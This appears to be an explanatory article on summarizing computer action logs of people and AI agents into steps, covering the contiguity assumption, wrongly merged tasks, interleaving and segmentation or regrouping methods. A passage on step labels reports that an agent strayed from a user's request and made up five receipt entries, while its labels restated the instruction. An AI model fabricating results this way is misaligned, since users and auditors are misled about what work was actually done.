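# Contiguity assumptions and wrongly merged tasks in summaries of computer actions

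## How an action log becomes a list of steps, and where contiguity enters

An action log is a time-ordered record of what a person or an AI agent did on a computer: clicks, keystrokes, commands, and calls to tools such as a file editor or a web search. People use these logs to audit work, find out why it failed, or decide which parts of it to automate. Raw logs are too long and detailed for most of these purposes, so software condenses them into a short list of steps, with one line of text for each group of actions. The software usually relies on the contiguity assumption, which is that each step is an unbroken run of actions belonging to one task, or piece of work with its own goal. The assumption fails when a log mixes several tasks, and the summary can then include connections between unrelated events.

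### What a log contains

When a person uses a computer, the usual record is a user interaction log, in which each event is one interaction with the screen. Abb and Rehse (2022), in *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, compared nine commercial tools with twelve research approaches to recording such logs. Six attributes appeared in more than half of the research logs: the type of action, the screen element it acted on, the position of that element in the interface (such as a cell in a worksheet in a workbook), the application, any text the user typed, and a timestamp. None of the six records the action's purpose. Most of the research logs initially had no label linking each event to a particular execution of a process, and in the commercial tools someone has to add that label by hand.

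Single events also mean very little on their own. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5). You have to compare the screenshots before and after the click to tell that it brought a particular application to the front. Logs can also contain thousands of these events. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human work sessions and 64 agent runs on the same 16 tasks. The human sessions averaged 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after software joined consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. The agent runs averaged about 34, partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action where a person types a phrase.

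An agent's log contains prompts, calls to the language model, and tool calls with their results. If the recorder also captures operating system activity, the log includes the processes and file operations that those tool calls start. Jiang and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as a meaningful unit, with no screenshots to interpret. The order of entries doesn't always show which result belongs to which command, because coding agents sometimes issue several commands before any result comes back. The team needed a special rule to match them. Agent logs can carry more labels than logs of human actions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for this kind of logging, includes fields for the operation, the agent, the conversation and the type of error. However, a conversation can cover several tasks, which would then all share one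 conversation identifier.

An agent's log can take a long time to read even if it contains fewer actions. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failed attempts at one software deployment, totaling 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), and estimates that reading the three transcripts would take hours. The way software arranges a log also affects how quickly people can use it. In a small study in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people took an average of 145 seconds to answer one question about an agent's run in a standard viewer, and 90 seconds in a display that separated different kinds of activity.

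### Grouping, then labelling

A summarizer has to group actions and write a line for each group. Wang and colleagues describe the job as dividing the activity into intervals and giving each interval a sub-goal in plain language. Their software cuts wherever one screenshot differs sharply from the next. A language model then joins neighbouring pieces that seem to belong together and names the resulting segments. The published prompt for joining pieces checks only whether the two screens show the same software. Some shipped products also summarize actions on a smaller scale. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can emit a line such as "Read 3 files and edited 1 file" with a list of the tool calls it covers, according to HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.ToolUseSummaryMessage*, a page documenting a third-party client library.

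The labels depend on how the actions are grouped. A labeller that must give a run of actions a single sub-goal has to come up with a purpose that covers all of them, even if they had no shared purpose.

There are two ways to form the groups. A segmentation cuts the log into consecutive runs. A partition is any division of the actions into groups, with each action in exactly one group, and its groups may have gaps. Every segmentation is a partition, but most partitions are not segmentations. The requirement that an action belong to exactly one group seems to cost little in practice: in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, human annotators judged that 98.3% of agent steps served a single subgoal. (In process mining, the study of work through event logs, "segmentation" has a looser sense. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process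 Automation* (2025) applies the word to extracting the separate executions of a routine from a log, a definition that does not by itself rule out gaps.)

Contiguity enters at the grouping stage, sometimes as a stated theory and sometimes as an instruction in a prompt. Zheng and colleagues state that a task "occupies a contiguous span" and breaks down into smaller contiguous subtasks. They divide a session into named intervals that together cover every action. One interval spans the whole session, and any two intervals are either disjoint or nested. The software writes a mark only where the task changes, and each later action takes the label of the latest mark. Other work gives the rule to a language model as an instruction. For example, the prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) requires segments to "cover every action exactly once consecutively", and *HISR*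 (2026) prompts for "several consecutive segments".

A thread is all the actions that serve one task, whether or not they are adjacent. If events *i* and *k* belong to one thread and event *j*, somewhere between them, belongs to another, any unbroken run that contains *i* and *k* also contains *j*. The segmentation must then either include *j* in the step or split the thread. It can therefore represent a thread as one step, without including other tasks' actions, only if the thread has no gaps. Nesting doesn't solve this, because a smaller interval that marks off *j* still sits inside the interval for the surrounding thread, so the hierarchy presents *j* as a subtask of a task it doesn't serve.

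Jiang and colleagues drop the contiguity assumption and define a task by a "possibly non-contiguous subsequence" of events. In their worked example, someone builds a website for a research study. Their method finds three tasks in the session, none of them contiguous.

### Ten events and three threads

Suppose a person is finishing a sales report while the computer makes a backup.

| Event | What happens | Thread |
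|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the sales report | Report |
| 2 | A backup starts in the background | Backup |
| 3 | Correct the totals | Report |
| 4 | The backup deletes old archive copies | Backup |
| 5 | Save the report | Report |
| 6 | Accept a meeting invitation that pops up | Meeting |
| 7 | Attach the report to an email | Report |
| 8 | The backup finishes | Backup |
| 9 | Send the email | Report |
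| 10 | Close the report | Report |

The report thread is {1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10}, the backup is {2, 4, 8}, and the meeting is {6}. A summarizer that wants two contiguous steps might well cut after event 5, where the person saves the file and a new window appears. A plausible result is:

- Events 1–5: "Updated the sales report and removed its old copies"
- Events 6–10: "Accepted the meeting and sent the report for it"

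This summary reads well, but both links are invented. The backup deleted archive copies on its own schedule, and nothing in the log identifies them as copies of the report. Nothing connects the meeting with the email either; the invitation happened to arrive between saving and attaching. Each line is a wrong merge, a step that contains actions from different threads and describes them as if they served one task. These errors are hard to catch because every verb in the summary matches a real event in the log. Only the relations between the events and the suggestion that the person did the deleting are false.

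Some wrong merges have a simpler cause: the method misses a cut. On two test logs, the method in *Identifying candidate routines for Robotic Process Automation from unsegmented UI logs* (2020) did not detect where one task's routine ended and the other's began, so it merged them and found 50 segments instead of 100. Placing the cuts better would fix that kind of error, but it would not be enough for the ten-event log.

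If steps must be contiguous and each must describe one task, the summarizer can avoid every wrong merge only by cutting wherever two neighbouring events belong to different threads. That means cutting at eight of the nine possible places, leaving only events 9 and 10 together. The result is nine steps for three tasks, with five for the report, three for the backup, and one for the meeting. This is barely shorter than the ten-event log, and it risks the opposite error, fragmentation, in which one thread appears as several unrelated tasks.

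Careful labelling partly solves this problem. A labeller can describe a mixed run without inventing anything by writing, for example, "Saved the report; separately, a backup deleted old archive copies." But the labeller must know which event belongs to which thread, and the cuts alone do not show this.

The numbers show how much a segmentation leaves out. With *n* events there are *n* − 1 places to cut, and each is either cut or left alone, which gives 2^(*n*−1) segmentations. For ten events that is 512. The number of partitions is the Bell number *B*ₙ, which follows from the rule

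*B*ₙ₊₁ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *B*ₖ, summed from *k* = 0 to *n*, with *B*₀ = 1.

This is because, once we choose the *k* events that do not share a group with the last of the *n* + 1 events, those *k* events can be grouped among themselves in *B*ₖ ways. For ten events the total is 115,975. Only one of those partitions correctly divides the events into three threads, and it is not among the 512 contiguous ones. Only two of the 512 avoid mixing threads, the nine-step version and the one that gives every event its own step.

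Allowing gaps within a step makes the correct grouping possible, but it also allows many more wrong ones, and their number grows quickly with the length of the log. A log of twenty events has about half a million contiguous segmentations and about 52 trillion partitions.

### Three kinds of interleaving

Interleaving is the general term for actions from two or more threads alternating in a log. Its different causes leave different traces.

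The most familiar kind of interleaving is deliberate alternation, where a person goes back and forth between two tasks, such as the sales report and an expense claim. Both tasks then have gaps in the log. A switch often shows up as a change of window or file, but it may not if both tasks use the same application. If each step must cover a contiguous stretch of the log and the summary keeps the tasks separate, each further switch adds one more step.

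A background process keeps running and producing events while the person or agent does something else. The program determines the timing of those events, so they can occur in the middle of any other task. Whether they reach the log depends on the recorder. A pure user interaction log would probably miss the deletion at event 4, since nobody clicked anything. A recorder that also captures processes and file operations, such as the one Zheng and colleagues draw on, could record it. Background processes also appear in agent logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code moves a running command to the background, the tool call immediately returns a result indicating that the command is still running, the agent's turn continues, and a notification follows when the command finishes. The log then contains the command's start and end, possibly far apart, with other work in between.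 Without the backup, three contiguous steps would be enough for the ten-event log: the report up to saving, the meeting, and the rest of the report.

A detour, such as accepting the meeting, is a short run of actions for another purpose, after which the earlier task resumes. The detour has no gap, so a segmentation can give it its own step, but the task around it is split. The main clue to a detour is that the earlier task resumes, with the same document in use before and after. A single detour adds at most two steps to a contiguous summary, one for itself and one for the extra piece of the task it interrupts. Without event 6, the step count in the example would fall from nine to seven. A detour can also turn into alternation later, for instance if the person goes back to the invitation to propose another time, and a summarizer working while the log is still growing cannot determine whether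 that will happen.

There are three main views on how to handle wrong merges. The first is that steps should stay contiguous, because most work comes in unbroken stretches and a simple summary that follows the order of the log is worth an occasional wrong merge. The second is that actions should be regrouped by content afterwards, so that everything done to the sales report can share a step even if other work happened in between. The third is that software should log each action with an identifier for the run, process or parent request that produced it, so that nobody has to work out later which actions belong together.

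## The case for keeping steps contiguous

Contiguous steps suit work that comes in bursts, where someone does one thing for a while and then stops or moves on. *Identifying Task-based Sessions in Search Engine Query Logs* (Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, 2011) describes search engine users as sending several queries within a short period and then going quiet for longer. The pattern was even cleaner in older library search systems. People logged in for a single task and logged out afterwards, according to *Beyond the Session Timeout* (Jones and Klinkner, 2008), so each login session was also a task. In logs like these, requiring steps to be unbroken runs does almost no harm.

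Requiring steps to be contiguous also saves computation. A summarizer that only cuts the log makes one decision for each pair of neighbouring events, while one that can group any events together may have to compare every pair. The search data that Jones and Klinkner studied contained 7,914 neighbouring pairs of queries and 305,946 pairs in all. The difference grows with the log, because the number of neighbouring pairs rises in proportion to the log's length and the number of all pairs rises with its square.

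Contiguous steps also have a clear order, since each one ends before the next begins. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they compared people with AI agents. They matched the steps in which a person and an agent did the same work, then checked whether the matches came in the same order, and found that the order matched 99.8% of the time. Steps with gaps would need an extra rule to put them in order. In the ten-event log, for example, the report thread starts before the backup and ends after it, so neither comes entirely before the other.

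Perhaps the best argument is that a reader can check a contiguous step against one stretch of the log. Someone who doubts the line "Updated the sales report and removed its old copies" can open events 1 to 5 and see that a backup deleted the copies. They also know they have seen everything the step covers. A step with gaps is harder to check for completeness, because an action that belongs in it could be anywhere else in the log. A defender of contiguity can therefore accept that wrong merges happen and still argue that they are easy to find. This argument is less convincing for long steps, and being able to check a step only helps readers who already have a reason to look.

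### Contiguity as a stated assumption

Much of the software that relies on contiguity does so without stated justification, but Dev and Liu state the assumption in *Identifying Frequent User Tasks from Application Logs* (2017). They wanted to find tasks that many people perform in a photo editor, and they began by studying how three log analysts and two product managers at a large software company worked with application logs. They drew four assumptions from example logs, and the analysts confirmed them. One is that users perform a task's operations "contiguously, with no or few outliers", where an outlier is an operation that isn't part of the task. The others are that the operations in a task can come in different orders, that a user may repeat an operation, and that one session may contain several tasks.

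Dev and Liu turned this into a score. Their software finds sets of operations that occur together in at least 10% of sessions. For each set, it then locates the stretch of each session that contains the whole set with the fewest outliers. The score, which they call cohesion, is

cohesion = number of operations in the set − median number of outliers.

Three operations that usually appear side by side score 3. If two unrelated operations typically come between them, they score 1.

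Ten experienced users of the photo editor then rated 36 of these sets from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to be a real task. Of the 16 sets with the highest cohesion, 14 had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.8. One of them combined opening an image, cropping it and checking its size. Only two of the other 20 sets averaged above 3. This is good evidence that operations that many people perform side by side tend to form a task.

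A summarizer needs the converse to be true, that the operations in a task tend to appear side by side, but the ratings are much weaker evidence for that. A task that people usually do in scattered pieces would get a low score and probably never reach the raters. The experiment also did not compare contiguity with an alternative, because the rival ranking, which did worse, favoured operations that were close together too. It measured the length of the stretch, while Dev and Liu's ranking counted outliers. The logs came from a single application, so they left out most of the email, browsing and background activity that could interrupt a task.

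Dev and Liu give a practical reason to keep the contiguity assumption. They write that the problem gets harder without it, because any set of operations that often occurs in the same sessions could be a task. Closeness in the log is one of the few clues available to software that doesn't know what the operations mean.

### Cutting at pauses

The simplest way to find contiguous steps is time-gap splitting, which uses only the timestamps. You choose a maximum pause, go through the log in order, and start a new session whenever the time since the previous event exceeds that maximum. A session can last for hours if no pause within it exceeds the maximum.

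The only real choice is the length of the pause. Search log researchers have tried values from one minute to two hours, and many settled on 30 minutes. Jones and Klinkner trace this convention to a 1994 study by Catledge and Pitkow, which arrived at 25.5 minutes.

Lucchese and colleagues derived their own value from a log of about 20 million queries that AOL users made over three months in 2006. They took the 1,000 users with the most queries, after removing those who were probably robots, and counted the gaps between consecutive queries in one-minute intervals. Short gaps were common and long ones rare, in a pattern close to a power law:

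p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α)

Here x is the length of the gap, x_min is the shortest gap they considered (one minute), and α, which came out at 1.58, sets how quickly long gaps become rare. They set the threshold at the length that 84.1% of gaps stay under, and counted those shorter gaps as pauses within a session. The 84.1% is a convention borrowed from the normal distribution, in which that share of values falls below the mean plus one standard deviation.

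Under the power law, the share of gaps longer than some value x is (x / x_min)^(1−α). Setting this to the remaining 15.9% gives

x = 0.159^(−1/0.58) ≈ 24 minutes.

Lucchese and colleagues report 26 minutes, and a slightly smaller α of 1.564 would give exactly that. (Their printed equation sets the share of longer gaps to 84.1%, which would make the threshold about 1.3 minutes. This is probably a slip in the notation, since their result fits the corrected version.)

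This calculation describes how long people usually wait between queries and uses no information about tasks. The 84.1% is a convention, and the threshold is sensitive to it because long gaps become rare only slowly. With the same power law, a share of 80% would give a threshold of 16 minutes, and 90% would give 53.

To see how well pauses separate tasks, Lucchese and colleagues asked people to group 1,424 queries from 307 of these sessions by task. Treating each 26-minute session as one task scored 0.34 on the Jaccard index, which takes all the pairs of queries that either the method or the annotators grouped together and gives the share that both grouped together. The annotators only grouped queries within a session, so the method had already grouped every pair that they did. The score is therefore the share of same-session pairs that belonged to one task. About two-thirds of the pairs came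 from different tasks.

Shortening the pause threshold lowered the Jaccard index to 0.08 at 15 minutes and 0.03 at 5 minutes. Shorter thresholds separate queries that belong together, but this drop is steeper than expected from the distribution of gaps.

Jones and Klinkner tested pauses against a more detailed set of labels. Their annotators labelled 8,226 queries, covering three days of searches by each of 312 Yahoo users. Each query got a goal, such as finding one hiking trail, and a mission, such as planning hikes around San Francisco. Timeouts found task boundaries with a precision of at most 70% according to the paper's abstract, or at most 70 to 80% according to its more detailed analysis, depending on whether the boundaries are between goals or missions. Precision is the share of cuts that fall on a real boundary, so even with a well-chosen timeout, at least a fifth of the cuts separate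 queries that belong together.

Precision does not count the boundaries that a timeout misses, which are the ones that lead to wrong merges. The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many were missed. Never cutting would be right for 54.2% of neighbouring pairs, and a 30-minute timeout was right for 66.5%. The difference, about 970 pairs, must equal the number of correct cuts minus the number of false ones. If 70% of the cuts were correct, the timeout made about 2,400 cuts and found about 1,700 of the 3,622 goal boundaries, missing 53% of them. The same calculation for missions gives 54%. The timeout missed more boundaries if its precision was above 70%, and fewer if it was below.

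One of the sample sessions shows why no time threshold works well. The person searched for one hiking trail and then, after three seconds, for a different park. Later, they left eight minutes between two queries about finding an auto body shop. A threshold short enough to separate the two hiking searches would also split the search for the body shop. Merging the hiking searches would be harmless if the summary said "looked for hikes near San Francisco", but a summarizer can't determine from the timestamps whether such a label is true.

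Time-gap splitting can still work well in the right setting. Jones and Klinkner cite earlier work by Radlinski and Joachims, who judged a 30-minute timeout to be more than 90% accurate on a library search engine. Jones and Klinkner also found that much of the problem comes from using pauses to find boundaries. The best timeout identified goal boundaries with 71% accuracy, but adding other information, such as the words that two queries shared, raised accuracy to 93%. A defender of contiguous steps can fairly say that the cuts were in the wrong places, although even perfect cuts would leave an interrupted task in pieces.

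Background processes can also fill in the pauses in logs of computer actions. If a backup logs an event every ten minutes, the log has no 26-minute gap even overnight, so the software never splits it. Measuring pauses only between the person's own actions would fix this, provided the log shows which actions those are. In an agent's log, a long pause may only mean that a command took a long time to run.

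### Cutting at loops

In repetitive office work, the actions themselves show where one piece of work ends. Someone who copies fifty student records into a web form will probably start each one by clicking "New Record" and finish by clicking "Submit". *Identifying candidate routines for Robotic Process Automation from unsegmented UI logs* presents a method that uses this repetition to split a log of actions into separate pieces of work, in order to find routines that a software robot could take over. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2021) explain the method in more detail in *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs*.

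Both papers use an example in which someone enters two records. In the simpler version, the log has ten actions: New Record, Full Name, Date, Phone, Submit, New Record, Date, Phone, Full Name, Submit.

1. The software removes the data from each action and keeps its context, such as the application and the field. Typing "Albert Rauf" and typing "Audrey Backer" into the name field then count as the same action.
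2. It draws a graph with one node for each distinct action. An arrow runs from one action to another if the second came directly after the first anywhere in the log. The ten actions give five nodes.
3. It looks for loops, which are sets of nodes that can all reach one another by following the arrows. Within each loop, it looks for a node that every path from the start of the log has to pass through. Here that node is New Record, and the arrow leading back to it from Submit marks the end of one record and the start of the next.
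4. It removes that arrow and searches for smaller loops. The three fields form one, because the person filled them in a different order the second time. This loop has two possible entry points, Full Name and Date, so the software breaks it by removing the arrow from Phone to Full Name.
5. It goes through the log again, opening a segment at New Record and closing it at Submit. The result is two segments, actions 1–5 and 6–10.

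The method works even when the order of the fields differs, and nobody has to mark where a record begins. It is also fast. In the 2020 tests, it segmented the largest log, which had 28,358 actions, in 3.6 seconds on a laptop.

The method, however, assumes that a given end action will be followed by the same start action. This holds when someone repeats one task but not when they alternate between two, which is why the method found only 50 of the 100 segments in two of the test logs. The way the team built those logs matters for interpreting this result.

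The team had one log of 50 student records and another of 50 reimbursement claims. To imitate someone working on both tasks at once, they interleaved the segments of the two logs, apparently keeping each segment whole. Every record and claim was therefore still an unbroken run, and a contiguous segmentation could have separated all 100 correctly. But if records and claims alternate, the main loop in the graph runs through both tasks, and the software cuts only once for each pair.

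The error score fits this explanation. The team measured edit distance, roughly the share of a segment that must change to match the most similar true segment. It was 0.078 when all of one task came before all of the other, and 0.331 when the tasks alternated. An average record had 30.8 actions and an average claim had 62.3, so a fused pair had about 93.1. Deleting the record from the pair changes 33.1% of it, almost exactly the reported distance. The score therefore penalizes this error rather lightly, since a segment that fuses two unrelated tasks still counts as about two-thirds right. The test was also mild, because the team apparently never mixed the individual actions of a record and a claim.

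The method also failed on one of two logs from real work, which employees of the University of Melbourne recorded while processing scholarship applications. It found five variants of the routines in one employee's log, and the employee confirmed that they were correct. The other employee had several worksheets open and often switched between them just to look something up. These switches disrupted the graph even though they weren't part of another task, and the method found no correct routines in that log. The team acknowledges that the method is meant for routines performed one after another and that real ones sometimes overlap.

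Detours cause a different problem, because once the software opens a segment, it keeps every action until the matching end. An email read halfway through entering a record becomes part of that record. Leno and colleagues say they can't detect unrelated browsing without a filter that understands the context. This may not matter much for automation, because a later stage looks for sequences that recur across segments and can skip whatever comes between their actions. A robot that enters student records doesn't need to read the email. But a summary has to account for the email, and nothing in the segment marks it as separate.

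### Cutting where the screen changes

Loops are little use when someone does a task only once. Wang and colleagues built software that doesn't depend on them. It cuts at sharp changes on the screen, then has a language model join related pieces. It measures change as the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels in consecutive screenshots.

On its own, this measure produces too many cuts, because zooming in on a page can change as many pixels as switching to another program. The language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore merges neighbouring segments with consistent tools, content and goals. In one example, adjusting a column's width, making the header bold and adding borders become a single step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model then summarizes the goals of small steps into goals for larger ones, up to the whole session. Wang and colleagues found that the larger goals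 were more accurate when built from the smaller ones. Building them this way may also carry mistakes upward, since a false link in a low-level label becomes part of the input for the label above it.

The method needs no pauses or repetition, and it works on recordings of both people and agents, but separate tasks can look alike. If someone answers a personal email in the program they use to send the sales report, the screen barely changes, and the method can put both activities in one step. A backup that runs without opening a window doesn't change the screen at all.

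Wang and colleagues checked the quality of the steps in two ways, again with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. In both checks, the model answers yes or no for each step, and the score is the average share of yes answers.

| Check | What the model receives | Human sessions | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-goal consistency: do the actions match the step's goal? | The goal, the actions, and a screenshot for every ten actions | 92.8% | 95.6% |
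| Modularity: is the step distinct from its neighbours? | The list of goals only | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The researchers also compared the model's answers with human judgments. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.637 for consistency and 0.781 for modularity. They describe this as substantial agreement, so the model's scores are probably a fair measure of both properties.

Neither check tests whether the actions in a step belong to the same task, so a fused step with a broad label could probably pass both. Suppose the first step of the ten-event summary were labelled "Updated the sales report and cleaned up old files". The consistency check would compare this label with events 1 to 5, which include corrections to a report and the deletion of old files. The modularity check would compare it only with the next label, "Accepted a meeting and sent a report", which is clearly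 different. In the extreme case, a summary with the single step "Did office work" would match every action and have no neighbouring label to be compared with. This is an inference from what each check receives, because Wang and colleagues did not try the checks on steps known to mix tasks. A strict judge might reject some labels as too vague.

The modularity check is somewhat biased towards merging, because the score falls when the software splits one activity into two similar steps but not when it fuses two different activities. The 83.8% for human sessions therefore means that about one step in six was too similar to its neighbours, which suggests that the software cut too often. The score doesn't measure how often the software cut too little. The recordings also offered few opportunities for wrong merges, since each worker had only one assigned task.

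Wang and colleagues report a related problem with step labels. When an agent did something other than what the user asked, the labels often just repeated the user's instruction. One label gave a script the plausible purpose of extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up the five entries.

Researchers could use recordings like these to test directly for wrong merges. They could alternate stretches from two sessions, run the software on the combined log, and count the steps that contain actions from both. They would know which session each action came from, so they would not need a language model to judge the result.

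## The case for regrouping actions by content

Jiang and colleagues built test logs in much this way, cutting sessions from the same recordings into pieces and shuffling them. Their software sorted the pieces back into tasks with an adjusted Rand index of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score expected by chance. A summarizer that only cuts the log could not have done this, because the pieces of a task were not all next to each other.

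Anyone who reads the ten-event log can easily see that correcting, saving and attaching the sales report belong together and that the backup is a separate task. Software can regroup actions using the same evidence, namely what each action did and what it acted on. Regrouping also works on existing logs, since it doesn't require changing the recorder.

A log has far more partitions than segmentations, so the software needs some basis for choosing among the partitions. Methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply beforehand, from a full description of every task to only a general-purpose language model.

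### Starting from a model of each task

Plan recognition is the problem of working out someone's goals from their actions. An influential theory from 1986 treated this as finding the smallest set of plans that would cover everything observed. Later researchers treated it like parsing a sentence, but that approach works badly when plans are interleaved. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, which dates from the late 1990s, Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013) started instead from how people carry out plans. They wanted to build software that could help industrial operators follow procedures in a crisis.

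Their model needs a plan library, which lists the methods for reaching each goal, the actions in each method, and any rules about their order. It assumes that a person adopts one or more goals, chooses a method for each, and then works as follows:

1. Every action that could come next in any of the chosen plans goes into a pending set.
2. The person picks one action from the set. In the published examples, each is equally likely.
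3. That action leaves the set, and any actions that it makes possible enter it.
4. The person picks again.

Interleaving needs no special treatment here, because it occurs whenever someone picks an action from one plan and then an action from another. The software recognizes plans by inferring which goals would make the observed sequence likely.

The paper's example is a space station with three possible goals:

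- **More power:** open panel 1 and start generator B, or open panel 2 and shut off two experiments.
- **More oxygen:** open panel 1, start generator B and start the oxygen generator, or open panel 3 and seal off the science module.
- **A higher temperature:** check the temperature and turn up the thermostat.

Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. No single plan contains both actions. If people only check the temperature in order to raise it, the operator must have that goal, and must also want more power, more oxygen or both. Goldman and colleagues report a probability of 0.66 for power and the same for oxygen. The calculation is short enough to reconstruct, taking each goal as having a prior probability of one half and each method as equally likely:

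| Plans besides raising the temperature | Prior probability | Chance of the two observed actions | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate power | 1/8 | 1/4 | 18 |
| Generate oxygen | 1/8 | 1/4 | 18 |
| Generate both | 1/16 | 1/4 | 9 |
| Generate power, use less oxygen | 1/16 | 1/9 | 4 |
| Use less power, generate oxygen | 1/16 | 1/9 | 4 |

In the top three rows, the operator chooses between two pending actions each time, so the chance of the observed pair is 1/2 × 1/2. In the bottom two rows, the operator chooses among three pending actions. The rows in which the operator wants more power have a combined weight of 35 out of 53, or 0.66.

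The model can also use the absence of an action as evidence. After the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B, power and oxygen each have a probability of 0.64 of being a goal. If the operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, power rises to 0.83 and oxygen falls to 0.31, because someone who wanted oxygen would probably have started the oxygen generator by then.

Who performed an action also matters. In another example, one action fits two plans equally well, and each has a probability of 0.67. If the person then performs an action that only the first plan contains, the second plan's probability falls to 0.33. If an assistant program performs that action instead, neither probability changes, because the program's action is not evidence of what the person wants. Similarly, if the ten-event log shows that the backup performed the deletion at event 4, a summarizer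 could treat the deletion as no evidence of the person's purpose.

The model is flexible in other ways that suit real logs. It allows one action to serve two plans, which a partition cannot represent. It also allows people to do something for its own sake, such as idly checking the temperature, so a detour doesn't have to be part of a larger plan. But someone has to write the plan library, which is reasonable for emergency procedures on a space station and much less so for a typical day in an office. Goldman and colleagues offer a formal theory with a proof-of-concept program, and they don't claim that it runs efficiently.

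Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, in *Automated Segmentation of User Interface Logs*, apply a related idea to office routines. Their example comes from their own university department, where an employee copies travel requests from a spreadsheet into a web form and also approves or rejects insurance for trips by private car. An analyst first draws a model of each routine as a Petri net, a type of diagram that can show choices, loops and actions that may happen in any order. For each routine, the software then does the following:

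1. It copies the log and deletes every action that does not appear in the routine's model.
2. It looks for the best alignment, which is the path through the model that fits the remaining actions with the fewest mismatches. A mismatch is an action that the log has and the path lacks, or the reverse.
3. It takes the matching actions. If they form a complete run through the model, it saves them as one execution of the routine.
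4. It removes those actions from the copy and repeats the search until nothing matches.

The first step separates two routines that have no actions in common, no matter how much they interleave. Routines that share actions are harder to separate. Both of the travel routines begin with logging in and opening an email, and Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the software may assign a shared action to the wrong execution when different routines interleave. This exception covers much of ordinary computer work, since most tasks involve opening, saving and closing files.

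The paper says that the method can separate interleaved executions of the same routine, but the published procedure casts doubt on this. It compares the names of actions, and a name such as "paste" doesn't show which travel request the employee was working on. The method may merge requests even when the employee finishes one before starting the next. Suppose each request takes nine actions: four to open the email, attachment, spreadsheet and form, four to copy one cell, and one to submit. The model allows the copying to repeat, since most requests have several cells. An alignment that matches only the first request leaves nine actions unmatched. One that matches the first eight actions of the first request, then the copying and submission of the second, leaves only five. The published rule ranks the second alignment higher, although it merges two people's requests.

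The chapter's worked example keeps the executions separate, as intended, so the team's customized alignment software may have a safeguard that the chapter doesn't describe. The chapter reports no accuracy figures that would resolve this question.

### Learning or measuring what belongs together

A classifier can do without models of particular tasks if it has enough labelled examples. Jones and Klinkner trained one to take any two queries by the same person, adjacent or not, and decide whether they served the same goal. They used four kinds of evidence:

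- the time between the queries, and whether one came directly after the other
- the words and characters they have in common
- how often other people search for one and then the other, as with "uofa" and "university of arizona"
- how similar the top 50 search results are

They repeatedly trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. They did the same for missions, the broader projects that goals belong to.

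| Question | Always answering "different" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal? | 90.9% correct | 97.2% correct |
| Same mission? | 67.5% correct | 88.8% correct |

The 97.2% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all pairs of queries come from different goals. The 2.8% error rate amounts to about 8,600 wrong answers, and only 27,794 pairs share a goal. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors would join unrelated queries and how many would separate related ones. The result for missions is stronger evidence for regrouping, because the classifier removes about two-thirds of the errors on a question where guessing does badly.

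Classifying pairs of queries does not by itself sort them into groups. The classifier might match query A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Lucchese and colleagues point out that Jones and Klinkner did not divide anyone's searches into tasks. Their own method does, using a measure of distance between queries instead of a trained classifier.

The measure has two parts. The content distance compares spelling. It averages the normalized edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one query into the other, with

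1 − |T(q₁) ∩ T(q₂)| / |T(q₁) ∪ T(q₂)|,

where T(q) is the set of three-letter sequences in query q. Spelling is no help with "kobe bryant" and "nba", so the semantic distance compares meaning. The software represents each word by a long list of numbers, one for each Wikipedia article, that show how strongly the word is associated with the article. It adds up the lists for the words in a query and computes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two totals. It does the same with Wiktionary and keeps the smaller distance.

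The rule for combining them, with the best settings, is:

- if the content distance is below 0.5, use it
- otherwise, use the smaller of the content distance and 4 × the semantic distance

The software then links any two queries whose similarity, 1 minus this distance, is at least 0.3, and treats each connected set of queries as a task. Two queries are therefore linked if their content distance is at most 0.7 or their semantic distance is at most 0.175. Queries whose text has nothing in common must be very close in meaning to be linked.

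Treating connected queries as one task settles the disagreement about A, B and C, because it puts all three in the same task. But a single false link between two tasks then merges them completely.

| Method | F-measure | Rand index | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 26-minute session is one task | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Clustering by content | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The F-measure is highest when each group contains all of a task's queries and no others. The Rand index is the share of all query pairs that the method correctly joins or separates. It improves the most, as expected, because treating a session as one task never separates any pairs within it. The smaller gain on the Jaccard index is a reason for caution. Of all the pairs that either the software or the annotators grouped together, both grouped fewer than half.

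These scores are probably slightly too high, because Lucchese and colleagues tuned the distance measure on the same labelled queries they used to test it. The method also clusters queries only within 26-minute sessions, so a task that someone resumes after lunch stays split in two. The annotators worked within the same sessions, so this splitting doesn't affect the scores.

A faster version of the method partly assumes contiguity. It compares each query only with the next one to form unbroken fragments, then joins fragments by comparing their first and last queries. If there are half as many fragments as queries, the joining takes at most about a quarter as many comparisons as the original method. The results are almost as good, which suggests that contiguity is a good assumption for a few neighbouring actions but not for a whole task.

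Search queries are unusually easy to regroup by content, though, because people type what they are looking for. A single click or keystroke includes no such description, so software has to find content associated with computer actions before it can regroup them this way.

### Following files and messages

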